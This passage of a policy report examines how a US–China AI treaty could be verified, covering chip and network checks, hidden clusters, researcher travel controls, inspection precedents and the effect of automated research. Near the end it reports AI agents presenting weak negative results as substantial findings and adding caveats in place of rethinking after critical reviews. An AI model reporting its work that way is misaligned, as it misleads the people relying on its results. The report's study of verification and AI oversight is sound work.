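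The argument also supports limits on what researchers say more than limits on where they go. An agreed list of questions protects the same secrets whether or not an engineer needs permission to leave the country. A government might still want exit approval, because a treaty would bind the inspectors but not the foreign companies and spies who might approach her abroad. However, nobody has shown that a state with tight travel controls is more willing to accept inspections.

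### Checks on declared chips

Technical checks start with the developer declaring what it ran on its chips. The verifier must then establish that the declaration is true, that the declared work follows the rules, that the same chips did nothing else, and that no other large clusters exist. Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to do this, none of which requires an engineer to confide in anyone.

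Chips could record their own work. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, which could sign a certificate for each job stating which code and data produced which model. An inspector would compare the certificates with the declaration. This gives the clearest view of what a chip did, but the inspected state controls the chip and may have manufactured it. Security features have often failed against much weaker opponents than a state. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high official certification. Engineers usually can't repair such flaws after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They also know of no complete method for recognising models and data that a developer has deliberately disguised.

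Network taps are separate devices that copy a random sample of the data passing between servers. If a developer declares that a cluster is answering customers' questions, but the traffic looks like it comes from training a new model, the verifier has found a discrepancy. Researchers still lack a full method for proving from traffic that a cluster ran only the declared job. Tapping every connection would require manufacturers to redesign hardware that they often package together with the chips. If the traffic is encrypted, the verifier needs the key to make use of it.

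The remaining approach combines physical sensors with partial re-running. The verifier repeats random segments of a declared training run on computers that both sides trust and checks whether the results roughly match. Power meters or other sensors then show how much work the chips did in total. The verifier subtracts the work it has confirmed, and any work left over needs an explanation.

Small errors in this calculation can hide a lot of computing. If 10,000 chips run for 100 days, the total is a million chip-days. If the verifier can estimate that total only to within 5 per cent, the developer could hide 50,000 chip-days, as much as 500 chips would do in the whole period. Baker and colleagues accept that these methods suit agreements that can tolerate sizeable errors. They list unsolved problems, such as detecting code and data that a developer has written to fool the re-run, and predicting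 how much power an efficient job should use. The re-run also needs a data centre that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

### Progress in 2026

Engineers have made some progress on network taps. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that sits between a data centre and the outside world and hashes everything that passes. The verifier receives only the hashes. Later it can pick some at random and require the developer to produce the original data in a secure facility, which checks the data without revealing them to the verifier. The device also changes the timing and certain technical labels of messages, where a developer might hide information. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other supplied, because optical splitters let the developer watch everything that goes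 to the verifier.

If a developer has misreported a fraction *p* of its records, *k* random checks will find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With 3,200 checks, the verifier has a 96 per cent chance of catching a developer who falsified one record in a thousand. The formula for staff disclosures has the same form, but here the verifier chooses how many records to check and selects them at random. An inspected state can't reduce that number by stopping its researchers from travelling.

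The device is still only a design, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. The device would make it hard to get the results of secret work out of the data centre, but it would not directly prevent the work. Their design also relies on other methods to re-run jobs and search for hidden clusters.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates two other tools, chip registries and location tracking by software, as feasible soon. It lists the tools that a treaty would need most, including meters built into chips and proofs of how a developer trained a model, as still requiring research.

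Export enforcement could provide a trial of verification methods. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how a verifier could estimate a chip's location from how long it takes to respond to trusted servers in known places. Officials could also ask a buyer at short notice to send back particular chips, which a buyer who had secretly resold them couldn't do. The paper suggests that the same methods could later support an AI agreement.

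Scher and Thiergart argue that in-person inspections can often replace technology that isn't ready yet, since inspectors can count chips and install cameras to show that none leave the building. *How to Catch a GPU* offers shutting the facility down as a last resort if doubts remain. These measures require the host state to admit inspectors, but they don't require it to let its researchers travel.

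### Chips that nobody has declared

All of this works best on chips the verifier knows about, and a covert project would use others. *How to Catch a GPU* separates the tasks of controlling chips under monitoring, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that are hidden. It predicts that the first two will remain manageable even if dangerous work comes to need fewer chips. New chips are fairly easy to follow because few companies can make them. For example, only three firms produce the fast memory that AI chips use, and one company makes all the machines that print the most advanced circuits.

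The search for hidden chips is the first part of verification to fail. Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. If states tracked every new chip from the factory, the verifier would mainly have to find chips made before the agreement. But millions of those exist, and a research project may need only a few.

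*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed less than the capacity of eight H100s. Barnett identified 36 innovations in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training a language model, and worked out from the original papers how much hardware each had required. The researchers who invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used one machine with less than a tenth of the capacity of a single H100. A method for spreading training across many chips needed about 50 H100s.

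Barnett counted only published successes, so his figures leave out failed experiments, companies that keep their methods secret, and much of the later work of testing an idea at scale. They also exclude innovations in the later stages of training. On the other hand, researchers with few chips would probably use them more carefully, so some of the innovations might have been possible with even less computing power.

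Hardware requirements have also roughly doubled each year. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. This would make covert research easier to find, but a cluster of that size would still be a tenth as large as those that satellites reliably detect.

Inspectors might detect a covert project when it tried to use its discoveries. Scher expects that researchers with a small secret cluster would want to train their final model on a large one, and that the verifier would already be monitoring most large clusters. He therefore proposes that inspectors review the code of training runs on the monitored clusters for undeclared methods. The review would fail if the state also had a secret cluster big enough for the final run.

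### Intelligence without permission

Intelligence services can look for such a cluster without the inspected state's consent. Some treaties have protected part of this work. Scher notes that arms control agreements from SALT I to New START authorised "national technical means", which usually refers to satellites and other remote sensors, and forbade the parties to interfere with them. Requiring researchers to get exit approval, or withholding their passports, does not stop satellites from observing or intelligence services from intercepting messages.

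The restrictions do affect human sources, because somebody has to meet them and win their trust. The CIA's conferences for Iranian nuclear scientists suggest how much that can depend on travel. A Chinese researcher recruited by a foreign service while studying abroad could still pass on information after going home, but he would be doing so under his own government's surveillance. An intelligence officer could also go to China to meet him, at greater risk to both.

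Interception can make up for only part of this loss, because a careful project would keep its computers off the internet and its staff off the phone. Scher thinks AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programmes were, since only its chips and data centres leave much physical trace and it needs few of either. A satellite photograph may show that a building uses a lot of cooling equipment, but not what the computers inside are training.

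Outsiders cannot easily judge how well intelligence services could manage with fewer human sources. Baker and colleagues leave intelligence work off their list of open research problems, partly because their study is unclassified.

### Foreign staff inside American companies

Restrictions inside the United States could also be mild enough to preserve some of what a verifier needs. The graded vetting that Khawam and Schnabel propose in Just Security would address the security risk and, unlike a ban on foreign staff, let companies keep hiring the best researchers from anywhere.

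The Noahpinion post *America is still beating China in the AI race* argues that China is more likely to cooperate on AI safety if the United States is comfortably ahead, and that America could squander its lead by driving out Chinese researchers. If so, a ban on foreign staff would make an agreement less likely. But this is one commentator's reading of Beijing, and a government that was far behind might equally refuse to sign anything that would keep it behind.

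Foreign staff could also matter to a verifier because a company with employees from many countries may find it harder to keep a violation secret. A German or Indian engineer who learned that an American laboratory was breaking a treaty might feel less loyal to the United States, and she would have another country to go home to. Neither the main papers on people-based verification nor Khawam and Schnabel's article measures this effect, so it remains a guess.

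Dividing researchers into separate groups might make a disclosure more likely. In the earlier example of shared loyalty, 300 people with full contact had a 48 per cent chance of producing at least one disclosure. If the same people form two groups of 150, each with its own even chance of being too loyal or frightened to talk, the chance rises to 63 per cent, although no individual has become more likely to talk.

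That gain disappears if the foreign staff never learn of the violation. A government planning one could staff the project only with citizens, and if it classified the work, the clearance rules would exclude most foreigners. Foreign employees may also be more afraid to speak, since losing a job can mean losing a visa. Vetting also looks for the foreign ties that might lead an engineer to report a violation.

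Even if the effect is real, it would help a verifier mostly in the United States, and would help little with a Chinese laboratory whose staff are Chinese citizens who need approval to leave the country.

### Covert projects and declared developers

The two cases differ mainly over how much the verifier must find out about covert projects. At a declared developer, inspectors know the address and can use methods that don't depend on anyone's travel. Scher suggests automated review of research code and full-time on-site auditors, like those the United States has had at every nuclear power plant since 1978. The verifier therefore loses little if an engineer there can't attend a conference abroad.

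When a state runs a covert project, the verifier may not know there is anything to inspect. Scher ranks whistleblowers first as a way to detect such projects, and they are among the people travel controls affect most.

The controls might help verification when researchers hide their work from their own government as well as from the verifier. Scher includes such rogue researchers among the likely violators. A state that wanted to stop them could use its list of important researchers and their trips to keep track of them.

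How much covert projects matter depends on what the agreement prohibits. Baker and colleagues consider rules on large-scale work, which they define as using thousands of AI chips for several months. A state would struggle to hide that much equipment, so technical checks could handle most of the verification once they were ready. Scher considers a ban on certain research, some of which might need only eight chips, so the verifier would need people to tell it about violations.

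An agreement could also move from one situation to the other as better training methods let smaller clusters do the same work. Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed limit could hold indefinitely, and see verification as a way to gain time for preparing defences. The longer an agreement lasted, the more its verifier would depend on researchers who were free to speak.

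## Whether a treaty can reopen contact

Governments wrote the rules on researchers' travel and speech, so they could also write exceptions for treaty inspectors. The main proposals for people-based verification assume they would. States have made such exceptions before, and those cases show how much an exception can allow and how many people use it.

### Private interviews in Iraq

On 8 November 2002 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1441, which ordered Iraq to give weapons inspectors "immediate, unimpeded, unrestricted, and private access" to anyone they wanted to interview. The inspectors could choose where to hold interviews, exclude government observers (usually called minders), and help interviewees and their families travel abroad for an interview. Verifiers of an AI agreement would want nearly the same rights.

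Iraq also had to name everyone who had worked on its weapons programmes. Hans Blix, who led the UN commission for chemical, biological and missile inspections, told the Council on 27 January 2003 that Iraq had supplied about 400 names. Earlier inspectors had learned of more than 3,500 people through interviews and documents. Iraq then added about 80 names.

By the same date the commission had invited 11 people to private interviews in Baghdad. All refused to speak unless an Iraqi official was present or the meeting took place at the government's monitoring office. Three people accepted the commission's terms in early February, and Blix called those interviews informative. By 7 March the commission had asked 38 people and 10 had accepted, seven of them in the previous week. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which handled the nuclear inspections, held its own interviews.

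None of the commission's ten interviews took place abroad. Blix told the Council on 7 March that it was hard to rule out undue influence on interviews held inside Iraq and that he would soon ask for interviews outside the country. The UN withdrew its inspectors 11 days later, just before the American-led invasion.

Blix thought the people who refused may have wanted proof that they had said nothing the authorities disliked. A minder or a tape recording could provide that proof, and some of them asked to make a recording. US Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Council in February that Iraq had made scientists sign papers acknowledging that disclosure carried the death penalty. Much of Powell's other evidence turned out to be wrong, so this claim may be wrong too, but scientists in Saddam Hussein's Iraq had reason to be afraid even if they had signed nothing.

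After the invasion of Iraq, American investigators found no stockpiles of banned weapons, so most of the people who had refused private interviews had no hidden arsenal to reveal. An inspector who can't get private interviews with Chinese or American AI researchers shouldn't conclude that their government is cheating, since frightened people may decline whether or not there is anything to hide.

Official encouragement could also explain the late rise in acceptances. Iraq had promised in January to encourage people to speak alone with inspectors, and most of the acceptances came as war approached. If officials could make scientists more willing to attend, they could probably also influence what the scientists said.

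Iraq was also a defeated country under sanctions and the threat of invasion, and the Security Council imposed the interview rights on it. China and the United States can each veto a Council resolution, so they would face such rights only if they agreed to them.

### What states accept voluntarily

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows what nearly every government, including those two, has agreed to. Its Verification Annex attaches several conditions to the right to interview facility staff:

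- Representatives of the inspected state are present at the interview.
- Inspectors may request only information that they need for the inspection.
- The state may object to a question as irrelevant. If the head of the inspection team insists, the state receives the question in writing and replies to it.
- The team may record any refusal, and the reasons given, in its report.

An engineer at a chemical plant can explain what a tank contains, and an inspector can check her answer against the paperwork, but the engineer can't speak in confidence. If the state objects to a question, its officials may answer instead of her. The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues lets a researcher's home state oversee the interview, so it is closer to this model than to the one used in Iraq.

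The convention is stricter about inspectors' own travel. Each state must give them multiple-entry visas valid for at least two years. A state may reject an inspector when it receives the list of names, but it can't remove her from a team once it has been notified of an inspection. Similar terms in an AI treaty would largely solve the problem of getting inspectors into both countries. China, which can bar foreigners it has listed, would have to agree not to use that power against inspectors, and the United States would have to issue their visas on time.

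A state can weaken even these limited rights when it turns a treaty into domestic law. The 1998 American act implementing the convention lets the president refuse an inspection he decides may threaten national security. A president could use a similar clause to keep inspectors away from people working on a secret AI project.

### Seismologists at the test sites

Contact has sometimes opened without a treaty. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to put seismometers near both countries' main nuclear test sites. They wanted to show that scientists could detect underground explosions well enough to verify a test ban, which the Reagan administration doubted. By July American seismologists were recording in Kazakhstan, roughly 200 kilometres from the Semipalatinsk test site, in a region normally closed to foreigners.

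The Soviet Union had suspended its tests at the time, so the instruments posed little risk to its secrets. When it resumed testing in February 1987, it let the American scientists stay but made them switch off the instruments during Soviet explosions, so they could not collect the data that mattered most.

The American government was slower to grant access. When Soviet seismologists came in late 1986, the State Department reportedly gave them visas but kept them away from the planned sites in Nevada because Moscow hadn't accepted a separate invitation to observe an American test. AI researchers could likewise lose access over a dispute they had no part in if a government made their visits depend on a concession about, say, chip exports.

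In 1988 the American and Soviet governments each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, which neither had allowed before. The seismologists' earlier visits may have made this easier, though Mikhail Gorbachev's wish for better relations probably explains much of both the visits and the 1988 measurements. The visits are a good precedent for letting experts travel and work together, but a poor one for private disclosure, because the seismologists were measuring ground vibrations and nobody expected their Soviet hosts to inform on their own government.

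### The rules an AI treaty would have to change

The interviews on neutral ground that Scher and Thiergart propose would conflict with both countries' current rules. So would Articles IX and X of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which cover the monitoring of researchers, whistleblower protection and asylum.

| Present rule | What it would obstruct | What would have to give way |
|---|---|---|
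| Chinese exit approval | Interviews on neutral ground | An unpublished requirement, perhaps based on the State Secrets Law |
| Chinese approval for relatives | Asylum for a whole family | Another requirement with no published basis |
| Chinese exit bans for technology violations | Detailed disclosures, and any later trip | The 2026 regulation and the 2013 exit-entry law |
| US deemed-export rule | Detailed disclosures to foreign inspectors | Commerce Department regulations |
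| US clearance duties | Unreported trips and meetings | The intelligence director's directive, SEAD 3 |
| US secrecy law | Disclosure of a classified violation | Classification orders and possibly the Espionage Act |

China could change its written law fairly easily. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress passed the exit-entry law and also ratifies important treaties, so it could amend the law when it ratified a treaty. Exit approval is harder to deal with because no foreign government knows exactly which order it would be asking China to suspend. A treaty could avoid this problem by specifying the result, for example that anyone the verifier invites must be able to leave China within ten days, whatever domestic rule or authority might otherwise stop them.

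The draft treaty's ban on retaliation would not be enough to reopen contact. It forbids restrictions on a whistleblower's movement, but exit approval applies to a researcher before she has reported anything. If officials refused to let her travel to an interview in Geneva because her laboratory was busy, they would not be retaliating against her. She needs a right to attend the interview as well as protection afterwards.

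Families make the same difficulty worse, because a request to bring them would itself look suspicious. The verifier could hide an executive's intentions by inviting everyone's family. But inviting all 544 people credited on the three Chinese models that Scher and colleagues counted, each with two relatives, would bring about 1,600 people out of China. It's hard to imagine Beijing agreeing to this, since it would give China's rivals a chance to recruit most of its leading researchers, with their families no longer at home to draw them back.

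Interviews at a neutral country's embassy in Beijing would be a less demanding compromise. The researcher wouldn't need to leave China, and international law forbids Chinese officials from entering an embassy without permission. The authorities could still see her go in, so everyone on the verifier's list would have to go, as in the regular visits that Baker and colleagues propose. She would also be within the authorities' reach again after she left the embassy.

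American export rules already include a licence exception for international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which an AI treaty could build on. The Commerce Department could write a similar exception for an AI inspectorate, but it would need to cover conversations and documents as well as equipment. It might also have to cover Chinese officials, since the draft treaty has the United States and China interview each other's researchers. Commerce has been least willing to make exceptions for Chinese nationals, so it would probably limit this one to facts about a violation and exclude the training methods behind it.

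The intelligence director could exempt authorised interviews from the travel and contact reports that clearance holders must file. The exemption would have to cover a whole category of meetings, because an engineer who had to request it individually would reveal her plan by asking.

Permission to disclose secrets is the hardest change on the American side. The president controls most classification and could authorise staff to tell inspectors about treaty violations, but a president who had approved a secret project would have strong reason not to. Congress would have to pass a statute to give staff a permission that is harder to withdraw. The statute would protect an engineer from prosecution whether or not the president welcomed her report. Ratifying the treaty alone might not help her in court, because many treaties have no effect in American domestic law until Congress enacts them.

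Scher suggests a different way around a government's refusal. An international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve search warrants for property, files and computers. The same judge could perhaps order a state to produce a particular researcher for an interview. The officials who control her passport would then no longer make the decision, but the order would work only if the state obeyed it.

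The draft treaty's penalties could also reduce contact. Scher and colleagues list visa bans among the ways to pressure a country that breaks the rules. A ban that kept out the country's researchers would cut the verifier off from the people most likely to know about the violation.

### Getting a researcher to speak

Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective and say that both have "strong precedent". The right to hold interviews does have strong precedent, but the precedent for people using that right freely is much weaker, as Iraq showed.

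In the earlier illustration, 300 informed staff with full contact had a 78 per cent chance of producing at least one disclosure. If a treaty offers contact to everyone but people accept at the rate they did in Iraq, ten out of 38, the chance falls to about 33 per cent. That is still more than twice the 14 per cent for a project where only a tenth of staff have contact, so the right is worth having. The true figure could be lower, since those who accept may be the people the government trusts to say little.

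A state can also honour a researcher's right to travel and still punish her for using it. It could let her go to Geneva and, a few months later, refuse her a promotion, cancel her brother's business licence or charge her with leaking controlled technology. The draft treaty forbids retaliation, but someone would have to prove that each act was a response to the trip. The United States and China would be the first members of the council that governs the agreement, so a complaint against either would go to a body that includes the accused government.

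Asylum avoids that problem for people who leave with their families. It doesn't help a researcher who wants to report a violation but keep her job and home in Hangzhou and stay near her parents. Her best protection is probably that nobody can tell who spoke. The verifier could also meet every interviewee again after six months and after a year, and ask the state to explain any absence. These meetings wouldn't prevent reprisals, but they would make them harder to hide.

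Researchers who took part in a violation have another reason to keep quiet. Scher notes that the draft treaty would require every party to ban the restricted research, and that penalties could include prison. An engineer who told an inspector about her secret project would then be confessing to a crime. The treaty would need to offer her immunity, at least if she came forward before the verifier found out about the project.

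Scher also suggests sting operations, in which undercover agents offer researchers work on a covert project to see whether they accept. Researchers who know about these tests may doubt that someone questioning them in private is really an inspector. Their own security service could exploit that doubt by sending false inspectors to find out who talks. Holding interviews in a known building, with staff whose names both governments have published, would reduce the danger.

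Leaders could make it safer to report violations by openly asking for reports. Scher cites a 1973 directive in which James Schlesinger, then CIA director, ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. A Chinese or American leader could tell AI researchers that they must report treaty violations, even those ordered by a superior. An engineer might reasonably doubt that the leader meant it, particularly if the project belonged to the state, but the instruction would still give her something to cite if her manager accused her of disloyalty.

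### What the US–China dialogue provides

The AI dialogue that China and the United States announced in September 2026 gives researchers no new permission to travel, meet or speak. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, contains no commitment on visas, visits or contact between experts. The passage on the dialogue that *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes from the White House statement contains none either.

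Officials run the US-China dialogue on AI, which a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called "intergovernmental", according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led a first session in September and that the two sides were preparing the next as part of their trade talks. They were still working out who would take part.

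The incident channel is more likely to bring specialists into contact. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, expects it to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He also thinks the channel's survival will depend on how it protects sensitive information. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* said one of the real questions was "who sits at each end".

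If both governments appoint engineers to the channel, those engineers will have official approval to discuss AI failures with a rival state. This would give the governments useful practice in deciding what specialists may tell each other. But each government would choose its own engineers and could vet what they say, so the channel would be unsuitable for reporting a secret project.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Xinhua account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI safety and said AI should always remain under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed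 to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

VOA expected the next round of the AI dialogue around the time of the Shenzhen summit, while United Daily News gave the date as the 27th, evidently of November. Before the summit, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

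Unofficial talks currently offer experts more contact than the official dialogue does. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology at Johns Hopkins University and the think tank New America, took part in several discussions of AI in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026. In KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), she says people speak more candidly when they don't have to reach a public consensus. Because these talks took place in China, Chinese participants didn't need permission to go abroad, and the authorities could more easily find out who attended.

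Unofficial talks have influenced official policy before. After China broke off military talks with the United States in 2022, Sarah Beran, then the top China official on the US National Security Council, and her colleagues used unofficial meetings to try out ideas for restarting them. The two presidents agreed to restart the military talks in 2023. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, told KPBS that years of quiet discussion also led to the 2024 agreement that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Experts could test terms for visits and interviews in the same way, long before either government is ready to negotiate a treaty.

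Travel restrictions have themselves become a dispute between the American and Chinese governments. Three American agencies warned companies that new Chinese regulations could prevent some managers and employees from entering or leaving the country. The Chinese commerce ministry accused Washington of misrepresenting China's business environment and said the regulations targeted no particular country, according to Sky News Arabia. Trump and Xi were due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

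## Whether automated research makes restrictions cheaper to impose

As AI systems do more of the research, such as writing code and running experiments, a government might lose less by keeping its researchers at home, because a missed conference or a lost recruit would slow the country's progress less. Governments would then have less reason to relax their restrictions for a treaty. But if people still have to direct the AI systems, losing some of those people could slow progress as much as it does now, or more.

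### What the restrictions cost

A government that restricts its researchers' travel and contact may lose recruits and drive staff away. Those who stay learn less from foreigners. Officials also have to administer the restrictions, and other governments may object to them.

Restrictions would probably harm the United States most through the loss of researchers. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) uses a sample of 675 researchers with papers at the 2019 NeurIPS conference. Of those who worked at American institutions, 31 per cent had taken their first degree in the United States, 27 per cent in China, and 11 per cent each in Europe and India. More than two-thirds had therefore taken their first degree abroad, though this is only a rough guide to where someone comes from. A later study by the Paulson Institute, an American think tank, found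 that 38 per cent of top AI researchers at US organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

Many of the most sought-after staff are immigrants. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025) reports that the 11 researchers Meta first named to its Superintelligence Lab in 2025 were all immigrants, seven of them born in China.

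Some of the damage from restrictions would take years to appear. Fry and Glennon (2025), in *Mapping the Institutional Pipeline for Global AI Talent*, followed 1,757 people with AI doctorates from top American programmes, over half of whom had taken their first degree abroad. Foreign students often found a supervisor from their own country, who could judge an unfamiliar degree, and then reached a leading company through an internship. Fewer student visas, foreign professors or internships would each interrupt that route at a different point. If fewer students came, a company might not notice until they would have finished their doctorates.

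China's losses are harder to measure. A May 2026 Bloomberg report, carried by The Straits Times, says the travel controls could make it harder for Chinese AI companies to recruit and keep staff. The report gives no figures for this effect and relies on unnamed sources for the controls themselves.

A few researchers' decisions about where to work could matter a great deal. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and ten had gone to work in China. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, now one of China's leading developers. If he had expected to need permission for every later trip abroad, he might have stayed in America.

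Travel controls could also set China back less than they would have in 2019, even if AI did none of the research, because an engineer confined to the country now has many more expert colleagues within reach. Half the researchers who presented at NeurIPS in 2025 had begun their careers in China, up from 29 per cent in 2019, according to figures from The Economist in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*.

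Nobody has measured how much researchers lose when they can't talk with foreign colleagues. They can still read one another's papers, but they miss the conversations in which people admit what didn't work. AI can replace some technical help from colleagues. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that attendance has fallen at sessions where the company's researchers got help with experiments, and that one team has stopped holding them. But those sessions dealt with faults in the company's own systems, which is very different from learning how researchers at a rival laboratory think.

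Automating research does little to reduce the friction that travel restrictions cause between governments. The US and Chinese governments have already argued over China's new exit rules, and however much code AI writes, a government will object when another country stops its citizens from leaving.

### Cheaper background checks

AI can also reduce the work of running the restrictions, whether or not it is good at research. Mark Nehmer of DCSA, the Pentagon's security agency, said in June 2026 that AI could cut parts of the background check process from "months to hours". In Defense One's *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, he describes software that makes many small decisions and then gives the evidence to a senior analyst, who still makes the final judgement. Nehmer expected the agency to have to process about 43,000 clearance requests a year.

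He described what the tools could do but didn't name them. The agency has already enrolled millions of clearance holders in continuous vetting, but its wider modernisation programme has run late and over budget. The savings may be smaller or come later than he suggested.

AI companies already use automated monitoring on a much larger scale, though they use it on software. Anthropic says an automated monitor checks every action by its research agents before they carry it out, and that this monitor examined more than a billion decisions in August 2026. A second system flags about 100,000 records of agent activity a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a human, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. A security service could use similar tools on researchers' messages and travel requests, which could let a small office track several thousand people.

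Faster vetting could also make restrictions milder, if governments choose to use it that way. If officials could assess a trip in an afternoon, they could approve more trips and refuse only the few that worried them. Faster vetting would help a treaty inspectorate too, since American officials could clear its staff before a visit instead of months later.

### A 5 per cent loss

Automation could change how much restrictions reduce research output. Suppose, using an invented figure, that departures, failed recruitment and lost exchange together reduce what a country's research staff contribute by 5 per cent. If people do all the work, research output also falls by 5 per cent.

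If AI does 80 per cent of the work and can carry on without the missing people, the restrictions affect only the other 20 per cent, and output falls by 5 per cent of that, or 1 per cent. But if every project still needs a person to direct it, work stops on the projects that lose their director, and output falls by up to 5 per cent. The loss would be smaller if the remaining staff could each direct more projects, or if they dropped the least promising ones.

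Reality probably lies between these cases. Let *s* be the share of the work that AI does, *c* the cut in what staff contribute, and *d* the share of output that comes from projects needing human direction. The fall in output is then:

*dc* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *s*)*c*

With *c* at 5 per cent, the formula gives these losses:

| Share of work done by AI | No output needs human direction | Half needs it | All needs it |
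|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 3.75% | 5% |
| 80% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| 95% | 0.25% | 2.6% | 5% |

Even when only half the research output needs human direction, raising AI's share of the work from 80 to 95 per cent hardly reduces the loss from restrictions. The loss depends more on how much of the output needs human direction than on how much of the work AI does.

Percentages also do not show how much research a country forgoes. Suppose a laboratory's staff produce 100 units of research by themselves, and AI adds another 400. If restrictions cut the staff's contribution by 5 per cent and AI can work without the staff, the country loses five units, the same as before AI arrived. If AI needs their direction, its output also falls by 5 per cent, and the total loss is 25 units, five times as much.

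A government could try to make up the difference by running more AI, but it would need chips. OpenAI lists computing power among the limits on its progress. Sheehan and Zhuang note that American companies have much better access to advanced chips, so China would find this harder than the United States would.

### What the companies report

The leading American developers publish their own measures of automated research. Anthropic rates its research and development on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, called "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. AI at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work. None of the measured work was fully autonomous,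 according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, a Reuters report.

Anthropic produced the figures from internal records such as Slack messages, and outsiders can't check them. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that developers have no standard method for such measurements and that AI systems may be unreliable judges of work done by AI.

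OpenAI counts time instead. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (each eight hours of an AI agent running) for every human workday. By that count, agents supplied about 76 per cent of the hours worked, close to the 80 per cent in the illustration. But an agent's hour may be worth much more or much less than a researcher's. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the number measures how much work OpenAI gives its agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

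Other figures from OpenAI suggest that its agents still depend on people. In the six months OpenAI studied, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. People still set priorities, judge results and decide which systems to scale up. OpenAI also expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks.

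Anthropic has already run into such a bottleneck. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, the company reported that Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code added to its products and systems. People now struggle to review all that code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, which cites Amdahl's law, the principle that speeding up one part of a process leaves the slower parts to set the pace. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 20 of them for human review. If AI did everything else instantly, the project would still take 20 days. Losing 5 per cent of the reviewers' time would then slow the whole project by about 5 per cent.

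Estimates of how much AI speeds up staff vary widely. In one survey, Anthropic's employees put their productivity gain at about fourfold. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, gives a low-confidence estimate that AI has sped up their work by a factor of about 1.55. METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, found that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report gave little evidence about the level of risk. Its reasons included the survey's sample size and framing, and its own earlier research showing how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

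A fourfold gain would mean AI accounts for about three-quarters of output, so a 5 per cent cut in the staff's contribution would reduce total output by 1.25 per cent if AI could work without them. With a gain of 1.55 times, AI accounts for only about 35 per cent, and the same cut would reduce total output by 3.2 per cent. Converting gains into shares of output this way is rough, since faster work doesn't always produce more research.

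### An independent test

The best outside evidence on human direction comes from Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave an AI agent the research questions behind two papers that academics had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, so the agent couldn't look up the answers. The agent, running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for model use, further credits for running experiments, and internet access. Its task was to write a paper good enough for a top conference. The academics who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

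The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers clearly failed, scoring two and one out of six. The agents tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets, then presented weak negative results as substantial findings. In both cases, they dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, never fundamentally changed course, and left more than half of the model budget unspent.

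The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human graders later raised and never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the research. An experienced researcher who read the same reviews might have told them to start again, and restrictions could make that kind of direction scarcer.

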